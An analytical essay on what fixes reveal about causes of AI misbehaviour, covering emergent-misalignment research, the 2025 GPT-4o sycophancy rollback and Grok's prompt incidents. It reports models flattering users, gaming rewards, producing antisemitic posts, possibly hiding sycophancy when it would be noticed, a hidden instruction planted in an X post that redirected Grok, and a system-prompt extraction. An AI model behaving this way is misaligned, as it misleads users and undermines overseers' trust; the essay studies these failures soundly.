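He and colleagues also worked on a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. No particular cue triggered its misbehaviour, so they trained it on 500 general examples of safe behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 29.5% to 3.8%. Because this training did not target anything specific, its success does not show what caused the misbehaviour. The rate rose to 14.8% after training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code, but this is weak evidence that the original fault had survived, because such training can also misalign a model that had no fault.

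### When a working mitigation is evidence

Engineers often do learn about causes from mitigations, which is consistent with Bayes' rule. The filter's success was uninformative because it was about equally likely under both hypotheses. A mitigation that acts on only one proposed mechanism is more informative, because it should work if that mechanism is responsible and fail if it is not.

Wang and colleagues built a mitigation of this kind. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's activations down into about 2.1 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. They then looked for features that had become more active after the bad training. The one that most strongly controlled the misalignment was typically active on the speech of morally questionable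 characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Turning this feature down in the misaligned models, a technique called steering, reduced the misalignment, and turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Turning up a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction returned them almost to normal.

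An intervention that can both produce and prevent insults gives much stronger evidence about their cause than a filter, which can only block them. Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the steering, increasing it until 10% of the answers became incoherent. If a proposed mechanism is right, acting on it more strongly should have a larger effect, at least within limits. The chatbot's developer could use the same idea without seeing inside the model. If hostile remarks in the saved notes are producing the insults, deleting half of the notes should prevent some insults, and deleting all of them should prevent more.

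A fix aimed at one place does not necessarily test whether the fault is there. This problem had already come up in research on how models store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact, they scrambled the model's representation of its subject so that the model could no longer correctly complete a sentence about it. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and recorded which layers brought back the right answer. Finally, they edited the weights in one layer to make the model give a false answer.

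Such an edit had an average success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Success was almost unrelated to where the fact had seemed to be. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's apparent location raised this only to 94.8%. If the edit worked by replacing the stored fact, it should have worked best in the layers where the fact was.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information held in another. Many earlier researchers had checked that they had found the right component by editing it and seeing the behaviour change, but that check alone does not show whether editing a different component would have worked just as well. A successful fix is evidence that it targeted the right component only if the same fix is less likely to work on a different one. This point does not depend on the model or the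 facts tested, though GPT-J is small by current standards and the facts were simple.

A change in an arbitrary direction might also stop the misbehaviour simply by disrupting the model, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares each intervention on a persona with a matched random one. The researchers also extracted the persona before training any model to misbehave. They argue that a persona extracted later might only describe the misalignment after the fact.

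Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, whether insecure code or bad advice about cars had misaligned it. Even a well-controlled steering result is therefore evidence of an underlying disposition to misbehave through this persona, but it provides little evidence about which training data brought the persona out.

A mitigation that was not designed to target one mechanism may still work better on some faults than on others. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports tests of seven methods for making a model more consistent, on models with four different planted faults. The training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of comparisons and reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly, in 63%. It reduced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, in only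 25%, and on the whole made it worse.

Given these rates, an improvement favours emergent misalignment over reward hacking by only 1.1 to 1, but favours it over sycophancy by almost 3 to 1. Sycophancy and emergent misalignment are easy to tell apart without this calculation. But if one misbehaviour had two possible causes, and a mitigation was known to help with one and worsen the other, its success would be real evidence about which was present.

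A mitigation's failure can also be evidence about the cause. The invented filter had a 5% chance of failing if the recent change was responsible and a 10% chance if something older was. Failure would therefore have lowered the probability that the recent change was responsible from 50% to 33%, while success raised it by about one point. Failure lowers the probability of a diagnosis even more when the diagnosis implied that the fix had to work.

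*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes such a failure. The researchers trained models on artificial records of an AI agent using software tools. Some of the records contained harmful actions because the instructions for generating them called for such actions, and models trained on the records became misaligned. The natural explanation was that the models had learned from the harmful actions, so the researchers filtered those actions out and trained models on what remained. These models also became misaligned, even though filtering is closer to removing the suspected cause than to covering it up.

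The harmful actions may still have contributed, but the misalignment did not depend on them. The researchers think the instructions had left traces throughout the records, including the parts that looked harmless. They could not tell whether the models picked up the tendency from the wording of the records, such as tool names, or from their structure, such as the order in which the agent used the tools.

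## What did the GPT-4o rollback show about the cause of the flattery?

In April 2025 OpenAI applied both kinds of fix to the same fault within two days. It edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery, then went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Within the week it also published an explanation of what went wrong in training.

That explanation is plausible, but most of it doesn't follow from the success of the rollback. The rollback is evidence that the update as a whole made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It doesn't show that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was responsible, or that several changes together caused the problem by weakening the reward signal that had limited flattery.

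### Two fixes in two days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched the new version over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night and started the rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the older version back overnight, and paying users were to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

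Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give OpenAI's internal names for the two versions in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The April update was HH, and the company went back to GG, which it had released in late March. In its own posts, OpenAI calls GG only an "earlier" or "previous" version.

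| Period in 2025 | Model version | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | GG | Old, or close to it |
| April 25 to late on April 27 | HH | Old |
| Late on April 27 to April 28 | HH | New |
| During the rollback, April 28 to 29 | GG for some users, HH for others | Probably new |
| After the rollback | GG | New, old or changed again |

Saturday's and Wednesday's answers came from configurations that differed in the version and probably in the prompt too. Suppose the share of flattering answers fell from 10% to 2% between those days. The prompt might account for six of those eight percentage points and the rollback for two, or the other way round, and we couldn't tell which from the two percentages alone.

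OpenAI had two chances to separate the effect of the new prompt from that of the rollback. It could have asked the updated model a set of questions under the new prompt on Monday, before the rollback began, and asked the earlier model the same questions afterwards. The rollback was also staggered, so for some hours free users had the earlier model while paying users still had the updated one. If both groups had the same prompt, asking the same questions from both kinds of account would have isolated the effect of the model version. OpenAI's two posts about the incident don't report either comparison or give a rate of flattery for any version.

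It is also unclear whether the rollback restored the whole baseline. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, listed further steps, including refining its system prompts "to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy". If an instruction against flattery stayed in place, OpenAI had restored the March model's weights but also added a compensating mitigation, a prompt the model had not had in March.

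### The prompt that got the blame

OpenAI did not publish the old and new prompts, but there is a fairly good record of them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, obtained copies that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had tricked the model into revealing. The old prompt instructed GPT-4o to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed it to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

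Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, sensibly presents this wording as Pliny's claim, because a model can misquote its own instructions. But the "vibe" phrase was very probably in the prompt, since OpenAI later said that it had not caused the problem and would be unlikely to say that about a phrase it had never used.

Before that correction, people had inferred the wrong cause from the success of the edit. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced that the company had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" but had "found an antidote". Willison therefore described the old text as the prompt that caused the sycophancy. He added a correction after OpenAI's statement, and noted that other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. An instruction not to flatter can reduce flattery whether the flattery comes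 from the prompt or from training, so the edit's success was not evidence that the old prompt had caused it.

The edit removed one instruction and added another. If the removed instruction had been there long before the flattery began, removing it did not undo a recent change, so the edit was a compensating mitigation rather than a partial reversion.

The old line may still have contributed. A model that training has made prone to flattery might flatter more when its prompt also includes an instruction to match the user's mood. To rule this out, OpenAI would have had to compare HH with and without the line, and Willison does not mention such a test. "Not the cause" could mean that the line had no effect, or only that it was not what had changed.

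Several people doubted that a prompt could do more than hide the problem. According to The Decoder, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and can't simply be switched off. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that an instruction not to be sycophantic might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If he is right, a drop in complaints after a prompt edit could overstate how much the edit had reduced sycophancy.

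### Whether the update made things worse

The best evidence against the update predates both fixes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH before its release and thought it felt off. It was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that some testers had found the model "slightly" off but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, people who knew the product noticed a change before any public outcry could have influenced them.

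The timing of the complaints also fits. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, they had been growing for about ten days, then rose steeply in number and intensity after the update. Increased attention alone could produce such a rise, but it less easily explains why testers had already objected to the same version.

The evidence that the flattery went away is weaker. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god (CNN, 2025). It replied that she might be one in a metaphorical sense, but that there was no evidence she was one literally. This answer is reassuring, but it covers only one question, and there is no answer from HH to the same question to compare it with.

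Users' impressions are also an unsteady measure. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), an essay written a few days after the rollback, questions whether people's judgments of a model's personality are stable, since what they find appropriate changes as they learn what models can do. Someone who spent a week reading about ChatGPT's flattery might object in May to an answer that seemed merely friendly in March.

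Before the release, OpenAI had run a comparison without most of these problems. It gave HH to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different groups use different versions at the same time, so that news and moods affect both groups alike. But OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, and flattery can improve all of these. The test would have provided direct evidence if OpenAI had graded the answers themselves for flattery.

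Still, it is reasonable to conclude that HH was more sycophantic than GG, though how much more is unknown. The testers' judgment, the timing of the complaints and OpenAI's own assessment all support this conclusion, and the rollback adds some further evidence.

### A baseline that already flattered

On April 27 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The rollback undid only one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, GG, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI returned to it because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

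Other evidence points to trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received a surge of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) is dated April 21, three days before the rollout of HH began. Briefly's summary of an article with the same title dates the first complaints to late March.

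The rollback therefore compared a very sycophantic model, HH, with one that was probably somewhat sycophantic already, GG. By Lipton's condition, only a difference between them can explain why HH was worse. Whatever made GG flatter people was presumably present in both, so the rollback could not test it. If GG had flattered users in 5% of its answers and HH in 15%, a rollback that returned the rate to 5% would have succeeded completely, but it would not have shown what caused the original 5%.

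OpenAI could have learned more by also testing the version before GG. If that version flattered users less than GG did, there would have been reason to suspect the March changes too. The company could have made this comparison internally and kept GG's other improvements in the public product.

Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, published the post *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) on May 8. He thought OpenAI had not run the right tests before the release, and he wanted to know what those tests would have shown and whether the rollback had worked.

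Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026) later compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which replaced it as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. They used 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, manic or psychotic ideas and pseudoscience. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, and two research assistants graded each of ChatGPT's replies for overt praise, support for delusions and six other behaviours. The researchers ran every conversation with both models, once through the ordinary chat interface and once through the API.

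In the chat interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. This fits the view that a good deal of sycophancy remained after the rollback. But this comparison is not between GG and HH, OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again before the tests, and the negative behaviours included harmful advice and escalation as well as praise.

The study also shows that outsiders would have struggled to make the right comparison. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat interface, although OpenAI's documentation had led the researchers to assume that the underlying model was the same. When they retested one API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A researcher who found less flattery through the API after the rollback could not have been sure that the rollback caused the drop, or that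 ChatGPT's users saw the same drop.

Outside researchers can probably no longer compare HH with GG. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI offered the March version to developers through an endpoint named chatgpt-4o-latest until February 17, 2026, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same month. Unless OpenAI releases the old weights, only the company can bring HH back for that test.

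### From the update to the reward signal

OpenAI's account of the cause changed several times in a week, although the fixes stayed the same. McLaughlin had pointed to the system message. By April 30 the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" when training the update. On May 2 it said the update combined several candidate improvements, including changes to how the model used feedback from users, memory and fresher data. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

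The May 2 post gives the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data only as an example of such a change. The update had added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Six months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that the teams examining HH had "discovered the culprit", namely that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This claim is much more confident than OpenAI's, and the article doesn't describe an experiment that supports it.

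The mechanism is easy to state in mathematical terms. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers that the reward scores highly. A standard simplification gives the idea. Let p be the share of answers that flatter the user before training, and let D be their average reward minus the average reward of the other answers. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how hard the training pushes, then for a small β:

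change in p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × D.

The model learns to flatter more if D is positive and less if D is negative, even if nobody intends either result.

With several reward signals, D is their weighted average, so changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. As an invented example, suppose flattering answers score 1 point lower than others on the primary signal, 2 points higher on user feedback and 1 point higher on another new signal.

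| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user feedback | Weight of other new signal | D | Effect on flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | Falls |
| 75% | 25% | 0 | −0.25 | Falls |
| 85% | 0 | 15% | −0.70 | Falls |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | +0.05 | Rises |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | +0.20 | Rises |

In the fourth row, either new signal would have been safe alone, and removing either would have made D negative again, which is the kind of combination OpenAI described. In the last row, user feedback alone causes the flattery because it has too much weight, which is closer to the New York Times account. Undoing the whole update would stop the flattery equally well in both cases, so the rollback's success gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between them.

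Memory's role in the flattery is less clear. The update changed when and how GPT-4o saved memories, according to The Decoder. OpenAI wrote that user memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse, "although we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". OpenAI did not say how thoroughly it had looked for such evidence, so its statement does not rule out a broad effect. What ChatGPT saved about users during the four days of HH could also have outlasted the rollback, like the hostile remarks in the insulting chatbot's saved notes.

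The ratings may not have been new to GPT-4o's training. In its first post, OpenAI said that it generally used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach its models. Only in the second did it say that the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on them. Perhaps OpenAI had already used the ratings in another form and gave them a more direct role in training HH. If the update was the first to use ratings as a reward, that reward cannot explain why GG was sycophantic. If it was not, too much weight on ratings might explain the sycophancy of both versions, but then HH and GG differed in how much weight the ratings received.

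Users' approval also influenced the update when engineers chose between candidate versions. They had made many, with slightly different training recipes, narrowed them down to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and then tried those on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, HH, stood out because people preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Picking the version users like best can mean picking the most flattering one even if no version was rewarded for thumbs-up ratings, so removing that reward would not stop users' approval from influencing the choice.

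### Evidence from other models

The rollback cannot test the reward diagnosis, so most of the support for that diagnosis comes from research on other models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that several AI assistants trained with human feedback wrongly admitted mistakes when users questioned them and gave feedback biased towards what users wanted to hear. It also analysed the human judgments used in such training and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. The paper concluded that sycophancy was "likely due in part" to these preferences.

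*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured the reward's bias towards agreement in various models and datasets, and found that it predicted the direction in which training changed the model's behaviour. This makes OpenAI's diagnosis more credible even before considering the evidence from HH. But a thumbs-up from a user who is enjoying a conversation may differ from a considered comparison of two answers, and the research doesn't show what OpenAI's ratings rewarded.

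Not every preference reward favours flattery. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) tested the reward model Starling-RM by having OpenChat-3.5 write N answers and keeping the one that scored highest. As N grew, giving the reward more influence, feedback on poems became less sycophantic. Yet Starling-LM, a model trained from OpenChat-3.5 with human-feedback methods, was clearly sycophantic about poems. It gave more positive feedback 70% of the time when the user liked the poem, but only 7% of the time when the user disliked it. Starling's preference data was synthetic, so it is a poor guide to ratings from ChatGPT's users, but the result suggests that a model's sycophancy isn't enough to show that its reward favoured sycophancy.

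Models can also become more sycophantic without any reward from human ratings. Google trained Flan-PaLM-8B to follow instructions by showing it examples of tasks. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that it repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than PaLM-8B, the model it was built from. Whatever effect the ratings had on HH, they probably acted on a tendency that other parts of training can also produce.

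*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers a different account of that tendency. A model should revise its answer when a conversation provides good new information, and some deference to users may be the same habit applied too widely. Models that were less sycophantic in the tests also tended to be less willing to revise their answers for other reasons, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. This account fits a model giving in to a user's mistaken belief better than it fits GPT-4o calling people geniuses, so it is not a strong rival to OpenAI's diagnosis. But it does affect how to judge a fix, because an instruction against sycophancy might lower the measured rate by making the model stubborn, and a test that measures only agreement would count that as a success.

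OpenAI could test its diagnosis by training HH again without the new reward signal but otherwise the same way, then restoring the signal and removing something else. On May 2 it wrote that it was still working to understand fully what had gone wrong, and it reported no such experiment. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* says that when OpenAI later introduced GPT-5, it described lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" than with GPT-4o as an improvement. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for this reported improvement to show which part of the April update caused the flattery.

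## What did the Grok prompt reversions of 2025 show?

The system prompt is the easiest part of a chatbot to restore. When OpenAI reverted to an older GPT-4o, it undid every difference between the two versions at once, whereas a developer who deletes a line from a prompt changes only that line and leaves the weights the same. Anyone with both versions of the prompt can check exactly what changed. Prompts also suit ablation, in which a developer removes one component at a time to measure what it contributes.

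xAI changed Grok's instructions after several incidents in 2025, which should make them some of the best cases for learning about a cause from a revert. They are less clear than they could be, mainly because xAI published almost nothing about how Grok behaved with and without the lines it blamed.

Grok also reads more than its system prompt. People can tag @grok in a public thread on X, and it answers there. Willison noted in February 2025 that Grok 3 seemed to search X for relevant posts every time it replied. An X user, Fabian Stelzer, exploited this by posting a nonsense word with a hidden instruction. When someone later sent Grok that word, it answered with a haiku praising a product called Glif. Undoing a prompt edit does not restore the posts Grok was reading before the edit.

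### February and May

In February, users found that Grok would not name Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the block was brief and resulted from an update to the system prompt. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, Grok told users it was instructed to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI confirmed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that the employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it "would help".

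The instruction described almost exactly what Grok then did, so it was the obvious explanation even before anyone removed it. Someone who is already 95% confident that a change is responsible should become only about 99% confident after a successful revert, using the earlier likelihood ratio of 9. The baseline was also short, since Grok 3 came out on February 17 and the public had used it without the instruction for less than two weeks.

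The "white genocide" incident in May is harder to judge because xAI did not disclose the edit. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Grok appeared to work normally the next day, and xAI said that an employee had bypassed the company's code review. The only detailed account of the edit came from Grok's own output, according to which the prompt required it to accept the "white genocide" story as real and to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated".

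If Grok quoted its prompt correctly, it was following an instruction. But the edit may have been narrower. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes it only as a warning about "white genocide". A warning about one subject could have affected Grok's answers on others. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can act unpredictably on such hidden instructions, especially when they conflict with other instructions. Reverting the edit would have worked in either case, so the revert is good evidence that the edit made a difference, but it doesn't show whether Grok followed the edit as written or applied it too broadly.

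xAI may also have done more than undo the edit. After the incident, Grok refused to discuss "white genocide" and other conspiracy theories, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. If it had discussed them before the edit, xAI had also added something, and the repaired Grok did not match the pre-edit baseline.

Grok later cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same edit. This explanation works only if xAI had not yet fully reversed the edit, or the edit still had some effect, when Grok gave that answer.

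### Sixteen hours in July

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler on X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. In a statement that Engadget quotes, xAI traced this to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and ran for 16 hours. The update changed software "upstream" of @grok, meaning code that the bot depends on, and inadvertently brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using.

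xAI did much more than undo the update. It disabled the bot on July 8, and for a time Grok either gave no answer or replied only with images. The Decoder reported that xAI had also added measures to block hate speech before Grok could post it. Grok 4 came out the next evening. By the end of the week xAI had removed the old code and "refactored the entire system", which means that it had reorganised the software.

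xAI also deleted a separate line from Grok's public prompt during the incident, which complicates the record. According to Czopek (2025) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, xAI had added this line over the July 4 weekend. It instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated.

| Time in July 2025 (Pacific) | "Politically incorrect" line in the public prompt | Old instructions | Other changes |
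|---|---|---|---|
| July 6 to 11 p.m. on July 7 | Present | Absent | None known |
| 11 p.m. on July 7 to about 3 p.m. on July 8 | Present, at least at first | Present | None known |
| After about 3 p.m. on July 8 | Deleted by July 9 | Not active in public | Text replies stopped, hate-speech block added |
| Evening of July 9 | Absent | Unknown | Grok 4 released |
| July 11 to 12 | Similar line added | Removed | System refactored |

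The praise of Hitler stopped on July 8 because Grok had stopped writing. When Grok started writing again, the old instructions were gone, but xAI had also added a block on hate speech and changed the software. If xAI had moved @grok to Grok 4 by then, the weights were different too. Any of these changes could have prevented a repeat, so the test is unresolved by Zeller's standard, and the improvement alone is weak evidence that the old instructions were responsible.

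### The lines that people could see

Most outsiders first blamed the public prompt. Willison guessed on July 10 that the root of the problem was the "politically incorrect" line together with another telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. CBS News carried an article calling the same two instructions likely key factors. The guess was sensible because both lines were recent and seemed to invite provocative answers. They were also the only lines outsiders could read.

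xAI then blamed three different lines. In the first, Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third instructed Grok to reply like a human, keep the post engaging and not repeat information already in it. Willison pointed out that the first line appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts that xAI had published. xAI had promised after the May incident to publish Grok's system prompt, but its published record did not contain everything that Grok was reading.

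The timing favours xAI's explanation over Willison's first guess, because the public line was in place by July 6 and the outbreak came only after the update late on July 7. But one day without an outbreak is a short baseline. Willison also suspected that xAI was copying its prompts to the public record by hand, so the published dates may not be when the lines took effect.

The public line came back on July 12, three days after its deletion appears in the record, when xAI added a statement that a response "can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated". *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of system prompts and what users think of them, reproduces xAI's published edits. These are useful, although the study's text wrongly gives "unauthorized changes" as xAI's explanation for July, when it was the explanation for May. According to The Decoder's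 *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI's revised prompts also asked for empirical evidence rather than anecdotes.

xAI had in effect carried out a reinstatement, putting an undone change back, although it did so in public and not as a test. Grok did not go back to calling itself MechaHitler. When users asked for MechaHitler's return, it told them that the episode had been a bug. This is evidence that the permission to be politically incorrect was not enough to cause the outbreak, at least in the repaired system. It doesn't show that the permission played no part on July 8. The public line and the old instructions may have been harmful only in combination, and the new line returned to a system that no longer contained the old instructions.

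The word "deprecated" suggests that Grok had run with these instructions before xAI retired them. If it didn't praise Hitler then, the three lines were not enough to cause the outbreak either, and something else must have changed in the meantime, perhaps the public line, the model, the users or the way the software inserted the instructions. xAI did not say when it had last used them or how Grok had behaved at the time.

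### What the ablations could establish

xAI's best evidence is not the fix but the tests it says it ran. To find the lines responsible, it "conducted multiple ablations and experiments to pinpoint the main culprits". If xAI's description is accurate, it had better evidence about the cause of its failure than OpenAI published about GPT-4o's flattery, because it tested parts of an update and not only the whole.

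But xAI published no data, such as how many replies it generated, how it judged them or how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. Anthropic did publish a result from its own prompt ablations in 2026. Without such figures from xAI, it isn't clear what the company meant by calling the three lines "operative", because it could have used the word after any of several results. Suppose it removed one line at a time. If each removal stopped the antisemitic replies, the lines caused them only in combination. If each removal made the replies somewhat rarer, each line contributed separately. If no single removal made a difference but removing all three did, any one of the lines may have been enough to produce the replies.

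Three lines can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible prompts. If the worst prompt produced one antisemitic reply in 1,000, xAI would need about 3,000 replies from it to have a 95% chance of seeing an antisemitic one, or 24,000 replies to test all eight prompts this way. A company can generate that many automatically. It would need far fewer if it replayed the threads in which Grok had misbehaved, as long as it restored the posts that Grok had read at the time.

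The same test should also cover the public line. If Grok still praised Hitler with the old instructions in place and the public line removed, the outbreak did not depend on that line, whereas if the praise stopped, the outbreak depended on both the line and the old instructions. xAI had already deleted the public line when it published its findings, but it did not say which version of the prompt it used in its ablations.

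xAI did describe how it thought the lines had worked. They led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its "core values", and to reinforce opinions already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The statement singles out an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user. This phrase is in quotation marks but matches none of the three lines word for word, so xAI may have been paraphrasing the second line or quoting a fourth.

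*@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's conversations on X, provides some independent evidence that Grok copies a user's tone. In one example, a user swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water. Grok answered in equally foul language, but gave an ordinary factual explanation, that heat acts on the proteins in muscle. A model can copy a user's style without adopting the user's opinions, and xAI's explanation requires Grok to have done both.

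The explanation also implies that the antisemitic replies should have appeared mainly in threads that were already hostile. Many may have, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, and The Decoder mentions antisemitic replies in threads with no clear context for them. Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" doesn't easily account for these replies either. xAI could settle this by counting how many of the antisemitic replies followed hostile posts. Outsiders would find it harder, because some of the replies have since disappeared from X.

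### The role of the model

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is plausible if xAI meant that it had not changed the weights on July 7. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that a change in the training data would not explain why Grok became so antisemitic after a single update. The Forward also notes that the antisemitic replies came from the public account on X, which fits a fault in the software around that account, although the account also received more provocation than a private chat would.

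The claim cannot be right if xAI meant that the model played no part. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so an instruction to be engaging and unafraid of offence can produce praise of Hitler only if something in the weights connects the two. The lines may have been the trigger, but the model must also have had an underlying disposition.

Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, made this objection within days. He argued that a small change to a system prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Even if the prompt had unlocked the behaviour, he wrote, its ability to do so suggested a looser approach to safety at xAI. The blogger Sean Goedecke took a view close to the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character and the system prompt narrows the selection further.

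Bicking's claim about other models is plausible, but he did not report testing it. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, which suggests that at least one competitor's model has a similar disposition. However, they brought it out by changing the model's activations, and a persona that is hard to bring out with a prompt is much less dangerous in a public product.

To test both claims, someone would have to give the same threads to Grok 3 and to another model, each with and without the three lines. Suppose Grok praised Hitler in 2% of its replies with the lines and never without them, while the other model never did so in either case. Then the lines would explain why Grok misbehaved on July 8 but not on July 6, and a difference between the models would explain why Grok misbehaved when the other model did not. If the other model also praised Hitler in 2% of its replies with the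 lines, xAI's emphasis on the prompt would look much more reasonable.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The closest is a New York Times analysis described in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July 6 prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

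In the same analysis, the first update after the July incident shifted Grok's answers clearly to the left, and this was reversed days later, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. The reporters chose the prompt and asked the same questions each time, so neither angry users nor press coverage could have produced the shift. The results are good evidence that xAI's prompts affected Grok's politics, but they don't isolate the effect of the words "politically incorrect", because several lines changed together.

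FlowingData (2025) reports that by July 11 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these prompts gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The experiment therefore suggests that the prompt had a large effect on Grok's political slant. It can't establish what happened on July 8, because the reporters asked about policy, not Hitler, and the published prompts did not contain the line about offending people.

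The sources of the disposition are even less certain. xAI's later training is a better candidate than the unfiltered internet text on which developers first train such models. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, cited that early training when he told NPR that he was not surprised (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025), but every large chatbot starts from text of this kind, so it doesn't explain why Grok failed and others did not. According to CBS News, xAI instructed the people who rated training examples to look for "woke ideology". *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* adds that xAI also told them, in the same guidance, to avoid racism and antisemitism. Training on such ratings could have made Grok more likely to offend, even if no one at xAI wanted it to be antisemitic.

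A later comparison of models bears on one part of the question, how far Grok goes to please the person it is talking to. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, varying the opinions the user revealed. One topic was whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The users disliked it, were neutral or liked it, and a judge scored each system's stated position from 0 to 10. Grok 4.3's score moved by 4.34 points for each step in the user's opinion, the most of the six systems. GPT's moved by 2.56 points and Claude's by 1.88.

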